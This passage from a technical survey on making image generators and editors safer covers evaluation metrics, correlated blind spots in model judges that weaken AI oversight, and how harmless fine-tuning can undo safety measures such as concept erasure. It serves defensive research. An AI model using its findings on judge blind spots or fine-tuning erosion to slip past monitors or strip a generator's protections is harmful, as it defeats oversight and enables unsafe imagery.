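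FID also depends on the number of pictures. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) describes a substantial bias in small samples. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues, who used fewer captions, measured a much higher FID for the original Stable Diffusion than Poppi and colleagues did.

SSIM and similar scores do compare individual pictures, but they favor editors that change too little. *LUSD* (2025) tested a "Do Nothing" method that returned every source image unchanged. It ranked first on three common measures, including DINO similarity, even though these compared its output with a correctly edited picture. In the object-removal tests of *SatEdit* (2026), the editor with the best SSIM changed the target object less than SatEdit did. The CLIP score alone does not solve this problem, because an unedited picture can score nearly as well as an edited one.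 In *Inverse-and-Edit* (2025), unedited pictures scored 20.1 and real edits scored between 20.7 and 23.3. Including a do-nothing editor in every comparison reveals these weaknesses.

SSIM can also be too harsh. It falls sharply if a picture shifts by a few pixels, a change no user would notice. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) found that some editing settings lowered SSIM outside the edited area while GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, rated preservation as high as before.

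An edit that changes few pixels can still remove something important to the person in the picture. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that AI editing removed all visible signs of a woman's rare skin condition from her employer's photograph of her. BBC Wales tried several tools and found that they also removed visible differences. A score for the whole image would barely reflect such a change.

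It works better to score the edit and the rest of the image separately than to combine the scores. *GIE-Bench* (2025) does this because a combined score would hide the trade-off between them, and it measures preservation only outside the area that should change. *Balancing Preservation and Modification* (2025) also scores the two regions separately. Where the harm fills most of the picture, a checklist is more practical. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026) has a model write a checklist for each request before any scoring, and uses the same list for every editor. Changes that were requested do not count as lost content.

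For a harmful request, the checklist can use yes/no questions like those in SafetyPairs, with one score for removing the harm and another for keeping the rest. Questions about faces, skin, wheelchairs and lettering would detect losses that a general score misses.

### Judge models with shared blind spots

A model that both filters the training pairs and judges the results can miss the same harm twice, and adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. The usual formula for correlated measurements turns n judges with an average correlation of ρ into this many independent ones:

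n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten judges, this gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, which matches their estimate. Three judges with the same correlation would count as about two.

A judge from a different company is not fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), language models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, so a stronger judge may not remove the problem. These studies used language models on text, and the correlations could be higher or lower for pictures.

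UniSAFE has some of this overlap, because Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write its requests and was one of its three judges. Lee and colleagues treat the judges' close agreement as a sign of robustness, but shared errors would also produce agreement. Their human check is better evidence, since the judges' average ratings had a correlation of 0.962 with people's average ratings. OVERT used Gemini 2.0 Flash both to write and to filter its prompts, so people checked 100 prompts per category. In every category, more than 92% of the prompts that the model had labelled harmless were harmless.

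A developer should check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand, even if the judge comes from a different model family than the filter.

### Keeping test data apart

The developer should divide the original scenes or photographs into training and test sets before making any pairs, so that every edited version, crop and rewording stays in the same set. If finished pairs are split at random, the fight outside the bakery may go into training and the conversation into the test, and the model will effectively have seen the test picture. A search for near-duplicates can also find scenes that differ only slightly. OVERT removed prompts whose meaning was too similar, and image features allow a similar search for pictures.

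A model can also learn patterns specific to the tools that made its training data. At least part of the test should therefore use a different language model, generator and editor, and include a category of harm absent from training. For Uni-SafeBench, people rewrote the machine-written editing requests to sound like real users' requests.

Public benchmarks may overlap with the training data. Uni-SafeBench takes some of its questions from VLGuard, a dataset that developers also use for safety fine-tuning, though its malicious edits are new. The everyday photographs that Yang and colleagues used come from MagicBrush, which SuperEdit used for training. They would be a poor test of how an editor trained on MagicBrush handles new pictures.

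The developer should choose the training settings with a separate validation set and use the final test only after the settings are fixed. The developer also needs several training runs, because in the experiment by Aerni and colleagues, refusals of an unfamiliar phrase depended on the random seed, and a developer unaware of the phrase could not have known which run was better.

### From test rates to everyday mistakes

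A test set contains far more harmful requests than most services receive, so its rates need converting before they describe everyday use. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of those that the model refuses, and f the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The share of refusals that are mistakes is:

(1 − p)f / (pr + (1 − p)f)

If a model refused harmful and harmless requests at VisTA's rates for impossible and possible ones, 93.0% and 0.8%, the results for 100,000 requests would depend on the harmful share as follows:

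| Harmful share | Right refusals | Wrong refusals | Harmful requests carried out | Refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93 | 799 | 7 | 90% |
| 1% | 930 | 792 | 70 | 46% |
| 10% | 9,300 | 720 | 700 | 7% |
| 60% | 55,800 | 320 | 4,200 | 0.6% |

At 60%, wrong refusals are rare, but the model carries out 4,200 harmful requests.

The highest rate is plausible for some services. The nonprofit AI Forensics set up decoy image editors on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and recorded what people asked for without generating any pictures. According to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*, the decoys received more than 1,000 requests in a week. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual ones were attempts to undress someone, or about 61% of the total. A general-purpose service will usually have a much lower rate. Safety benchmarks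 can't be used to estimate that rate, and OpenAI says its own test results do not represent everyday traffic because its prompts are designed to produce forbidden pictures.

The false refusal rate also depends on the mix of requests. GPT refused 7.0% of harmless edits to pictures with sensitive themes and 0.7% of harmless edits to everyday photographs. If one harmless request in ten involved a sensitive theme, its overall rate would be 0.1 × 7.0% + 0.9 × 0.7%, or about 1.3%, nearly double the rate for everyday photographs.

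Small tests measure such low rates imprecisely. VisTA's 0.8% corresponds to about 8 refusals among 1,050 possible edits, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.5%. If 1% of requests are harmful, that is about 300 to 1,500 wrong refusals per 100,000 requests. Halving the uncertainty would take about four times as many harmless test requests, or roughly 4,200.

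## Later fine-tuning, and methods that need no fixed pairs

The results of a safety test apply to the model as it was when tested. Developers often fine-tune a generator again afterwards, to make its pictures more attractive or to teach it a style, and users do the same once the weights are public. Two experiments have examined how this affects safety. Both started from text-to-image generators that had not been trained on matched pairs.

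### Safe pictures, less safe models

Friedrich and colleagues took the seven generators they had trained on collections with different shares of unsafe images and fine-tuned each one on Alchemist, a public set of attractive captioned pictures. The set lists 3,350 pictures, of which 3,097 were still online, and four safety classifiers found nothing unsafe in it. All seven generators became less safe:

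| Original training images | Unsafe share of those images | Unsafe outputs before | Unsafe outputs after | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | 8.7 |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | 4.4 |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 5.8 |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% | 29.3% | 7.8 |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 30.2% | 4.0 |
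| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 33.1% | 9.6 |

The cleanest model was still the safest afterwards, but it now drew unsafe pictures about as often as the 5% model had before fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning ran for 20,000 steps, which repeated every picture about 1,650 times. Training this long can distort a generator's output, and a classifier can flag distorted pictures as unsafe. This happened when Friedrich and colleagues tried the same schedule on their model with the SafeCLIP text encoder, so they repeated the experiment with 1,000 steps and a smaller set of test prompts. The unsafe share of the ordinary 0% model still rose from 15.8% to 24.5%, so the long schedule doesn't explain the rise. The SafeCLIP model's unsafe share rose from 9.2% to 18.6%. It kept most of its advantage over the ordinary model, but ended up less safe than the ordinary model had been at the start.

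He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, started from a generator with a safety measure already in its weights. They used UCE, the concept-erasure method that changes attention weights with a formula, to suppress unsafe content in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Then they fine-tuned the result on 1,220 pictures in the style of the Japanese comic *Naruto*. People judged the output for 50 prompts, and the generator's own output filter blacked out some of the pictures:

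| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Safe | Unsafe | Unclear | Blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| After UCE | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| UCE, then LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| UCE, then DoRA | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| UCE, then fine-tuning of all weights | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The number of unsafe pictures rose in all three cases, and LoRA seems to have cancelled the safety edit completely. But some of the new unsafe pictures may be ones that the filter would have blacked out before. If every blacked-out picture counts as unsafe, only LoRA still shows an increase, from 9 after UCE to 15, while the total falls to 8 with full fine-tuning and 5 with DoRA.

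A second test used a version of FLUX.1, with no blacked-out pictures. UCE cut the unsafe pictures from 11 out of 50 to 3, and fine-tuning brought them back up to 7. That increase of four pictures could easily be chance. The experiment is a reason to retest a model after fine-tuning it, but it is too small to estimate how much safety is lost.

### Why harmless data can undo safety

The fine-tuning loss measures only how well the model recovers the new pictures. If no caption describes a fight, the loss is the same whether the model would respond to a request for one with a conversation or a bloody brawl. But the model uses the same weights to draw a figure in a *Naruto* scene and to draw a fight, so training it on the first can change how it draws the second, and nothing in the new data corrects that change.

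Friedrich and colleagues suggest that training on attractive pictures makes a generator more capable and realistic, including when it draws something harmful. They see the same pattern in 17 public generators released between October 2022 and early 2026, whose unsafe share rose by about six percentage points a year. Their own training runs fit this explanation less well. The 0% model's unsafe share fell from 33.5% to 15.6% between steps 25,000 and 100,000 of the original training, although its pictures were presumably getting better. The classifier may have been flagging poorly formed pictures early in training.

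Another explanation, from He and colleagues, is that single neurons often take part in several unrelated concepts. If some of the neurons that carry the *Naruto* style also carry traces of nudity, training on the style could reactivate both. One of their examples fits this explanation but doesn't test it. They saved a picture every 100 training steps for a prompt about a man without clothes. The edited generator at first showed him clothed, but by step 800 he was topless and looked like a *Naruto* character.

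The two experiments may have measured different effects. Stable Diffusion had learned nudity from its original data, and UCE only suppressed it, so fine-tuning could bring it back. Friedrich and colleagues' 0% model had no suppressed knowledge to recover. Training on matched pairs is closer to the UCE case, since AlignGuard and PAIR both start from generators that can already draw the harmful content. Their safety may therefore be fragile too, but this is an inference until someone fine-tunes one of them on harmless pictures and retests it.

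### The order of training

A developer who controls the whole process should do the aesthetic and style training first and the safety training last. If a later round is unavoidable, mixing some of the pairs into it would make the loss sensitive to harmful requests again. Repeating the safety step afterwards, as He and colleagues advise, can also take little compute with a method like PAIR, once the pairs exist. The developer needs to repeat the safety tests after every round, even if the new data contains nothing objectionable.

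Once a model's weights are public, anyone who downloads them can train it further. Someone who trains a LoRA on watercolours of bakeries could weaken the protection without meaning to. Before releasing a model, a developer could fine-tune copies of it on a few harmless datasets and publish the unsafe rate after each. Friedrich and colleagues still consider protection in the weights more durable than a filter. That seems right, but users can easily remove a filter from a downloaded model, so the protection could be more durable than a filter and still be easy to weaken.

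### Rewarding the model's own pictures

A fixed set of pairs can also go out of date during training. Its harmful pictures show what the generator produced at the start, but after a thousand steps the generator may be making different mistakes. Reinforcement learning avoids this by having the model generate new pictures throughout training and scoring each one. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts but no prepared images.

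Their reward comes from a model similar to CLIP. Before training, they average the vectors of some safe phrases and of some unsafe phrases, and subtract one average from the other to get a safety direction v. If a prompt's vector z points away from v, they shift it:

z′ = z + 0.5v

The reward is the similarity between z′, rescaled to length 1, and the picture's vector. For the bakery prompt, a picture therefore scores well if it matches a less violent version of the request. Harmless prompts keep their original vectors.

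The generator draws several pictures for each prompt, and training compares them only with each other. Suppose four pictures of the bakery receive rewards of 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.26. Subtracting the mean, 0.23, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.022, gives −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce the last two pictures and less likely to produce the first two. This resembles preference training, except that the generator produces all the pictures being compared and a formula determines which are better.

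The main model used about 1,900 prompts for nudity, which the chatbot Grok wrote, and 7,100 harmless prompts about the number, colour and position of objects. Kumar and colleagues also trained a variant without the safe phrases. On the 4,703 prompts of I2P, NudeNet counted exposed body parts, and a classifier called Q16 judged whether pictures were inappropriate in any of seven ways:

| Model | All exposed body parts | Breasts, genitals and buttocks only | Inappropriate pictures |
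|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 304 | 48.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23 | 2 | – |
| SAeUron | 18 | 8 | – |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, main model | 31 | 4 | 18.1% |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, no safe phrases | 15 | 3 | 33.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 15 nudity detections and 18.07% inappropriate pictures as results of one method, but the two figures come from different models. The model with 15 detections did no better than the original generator on harassment and illegal activity. The ranking for nudity also depends on which body parts are counted. Most of the remaining detections are feet, bellies and armpits, and without those, all four safety-trained models are within six detections of each other.

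The main model's broad improvement is more impressive because its harmful training prompts concerned only nudity. Kumar and colleagues report that 19.8% of the pictures from AlignGuard, which uses fixed pairs, were inappropriate. But they give no AlignGuard figures for two of the seven categories, so it remains unsettled how reinforcement learning compares with training on fixed pairs.

The effect on ordinary pictures was mixed. Accuracy on a test of object prompts rose from 42.1% to 47.8%, though the harmless training prompts resembled that test. Training on nudity prompts alone raised it to 44.1%. FID worsened from 37.4 to 52.3. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the synthetic training pictures and the real photographs in the reference set. That is plausible, but a change this large could also include a real loss of quality.

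One of their ablations supports the idea behind pairs, that a generator needs to learn what to draw instead of a harmful picture. When they only penalised pictures for matching harmful prompts, nudity almost disappeared, but FID rose from 90.9 to 167.5. With the shifted prompts, nudity fell further and FID reached only 98.5. The penalty-only run also had no harmless prompts, so the shifted prompts may not explain the whole difference, but the result fits the other evidence.

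Methods that need no prepared images still produce harmful ones during training, because the generator makes images from explicit prompts and many of the early ones will be explicit. The legal limits on making harmful pairs therefore apply here too.

### Steering without changing the generator

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, leave the generator's weights alone and train a small controller to intervene while a picture forms. Training needs 1,400 harmful prompts from I2P and 1,400 ordinary photo captions. At every fifth of 50 steps, a second small network estimates how unsafe the finished picture will be, and the controller chooses a strength a between 0 and 1. The generator then uses the corrected noise prediction

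ε̂ − 3 · a · d

where d is the part of the prediction that the user's prompt shares with a prompt for unsafe content. Suppose that, at one position, the user's prompt raises the prediction by 0.4 and the unsafe prompt raises it by 0.3. Then d is 0.3 there. If they push in opposite directions, d is 0, and the controller changes nothing at that position.

The controller is rewarded for lowering the estimated risk and penalized for intervening strongly. It receives more reward if the finished picture is safe, attractive and close to the prompt. On 647 unseen I2P prompts, the controller cut Stable Diffusion 1.5's share of unsafe pictures from 41% to 21%, and on adversarial versions of the prompts from 49% to 17%. SAFREE, a training-free method, reached 21% and 20% in the same test, so the controller's gain in safety over it was small. The controller reduced picture quality somewhat less than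 SAFREE did, with an FID of 15.8 compared with 17.1 for SAFREE and 14.4 for the original generator.

Checking more often makes the pictures safer but slows generation. With a check at every step, the unsafe share fell to 17%, but each picture took 4.35 seconds instead of 2.05. The risk estimate also misses what NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation tool miss, because they supplied its training labels. When measured with Q16, which was not used in training, the unsafe share still fell from 43% to 20%.

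*Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces UVR, the only one of these safety methods that covers instruction-based editing. UVR is built for FLUX.1 and its editing version, FLUX.1 Kontext, and requires no training. For each unwanted concept, a developer generates about two unsafe pictures, marks the unsafe areas automatically, and stores the network's internal vectors for those areas. When the model later makes a picture, UVR compares each patch with the stored vectors and joins the matching patches into a region. It then weakens the influence of the prompt and the source picture on that region and strengthens the influence of the safe patches around it. In generation, it also adds noise to the region during the first steps, and the model fills in the region as it removes the noise.

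Editing is harder because unsafe content in a source picture keeps influencing the result for most of the process, whereas a prompt has most of its influence in about the first three steps.

UVR's reported erase rates of 91% in generation and 77% in editing have different bases. The first is the share of 1,039 adversarial prompts that gave a safe picture, including many that would have done so anyway. The second counts only edits that started from one of 207 unsafe pictures. Comparing each result with the unmodified model gives a fairer view:

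| Nudity test | Pictures | Unsafe without UVR | Unsafe with UVR | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, I2P prompts | 854 | 207 | 40 | 81% |
| Generation, adversarial prompts | 1,039 | 449 | 97 | 78% |
| Editing unsafe pictures from I2P prompts | 207 | 175 | 46 | 74% |
| Editing unsafe pictures from adversarial prompts | 449 | 402 | 151 | 62% |

In the last of these tests, the erasure methods ESD and UCE left 397 unsafe pictures, almost as many as the unmodified editor. In the easier editing test, they left 94 and 102. An editor trained only on text prompts may learn not to draw nudity from words but can still copy it from a source picture. Training pairs for editors therefore need unsafe source pictures as well as harmful instructions.

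UVR takes 25 seconds instead of 19 on unsafe pictures and adds about 2 seconds to safe ones. It also works less well for some objects, such as weapons, which still appeared in 40% of the generated test pictures, down from 72%. Yang and colleagues recommend it for content that is unacceptable whatever the context, and say that medical, artistic or journalistic pictures need other checks. When a user asks only to add a necklace to a nude figure, UVR also makes a change the user didn't request. Any safe transformation has this problem of silent substitution.

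### Training an editor on yes-or-no answers

Kumari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs*, trained an ordinary editor with no finished edits to copy. Their work doesn't concern safety. The editor starts as a text-to-image generator and makes its own attempt at each edit. A vision-language model then answers two questions about it, one on whether the edit happened and the other on whether everything else stayed the same. For each question, the loss is:

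−log σ(ℓ_correct − ℓ_wrong)

Here ℓ_correct and ℓ_wrong are the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers ("yes" or "no"). Unlike the rewards in SafeDiffusion-R1, this loss sends gradients back through the judge to the editor's weights, so the training signal includes how to change the picture as well as how good it was. A second loss keeps the results close to what the original generator would produce, because a vision-language model can accept a picture that looks unnatural.

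The method replaces finished edits with about 3.6 million source pictures with instructions and captions. Kumari and colleagues report that the resulting editor, which needs only four steps per picture, performs about as well as several editors trained on pairs. For safety, a developer could add a question about the harm, such as "Is either man hitting the other?" The answers would have to be reliable, so the question should be about visible details, as in SafetyPairs.

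### Combining these methods with pairs

The four methods differ most in what a developer has to prepare and in whether users have to wait longer:

| Method | What it needs | Training | Extra time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | About 9,000 prompts, and lists of safe and unsafe phrases | About 72 GPU-hours on eight processors | None |
| Han and Lee's controller | 2,800 prompts and two safety classifiers | 20,000 practice runs on one processor | Risk checks and corrections every fourth or fifth step |
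| UVR | About two unsafe pictures per concept | None | 2 to 6 seconds on top of 19 |
| Kumari and colleagues' editor | 3.6 million source pictures with instructions, and a vision-language model | A full editor | None |

Their safety results come from different generators, prompts and classifiers, so the percentages don't show which is best.

Nobody appears to have combined any of them with matched pairs, but several combinations look practical. Developers could train a model on pairs first, then use reinforcement learning. Kumari and colleagues note that editors usually need supervised training on pairs before reinforcement learning, since a model that never produces a good edit has no high-reward examples to learn from. Developers could also use a few hundred pairs to test a reward before training. If the reward is often higher for the fight than for the conversation under the same prompt,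 training on it would make the generator worse.

For UVR, comparing the two pictures in a pair would show where the harm is, which could replace the automatic marking of unsafe areas. UVR's stored vectors come from inside the model, so a developer who fine-tunes the model later should probably recompute them. Recomputing them from two pictures per concept is much less work than repeating the safety training. But UVR, like a filter, protects only models on the developer's own servers.
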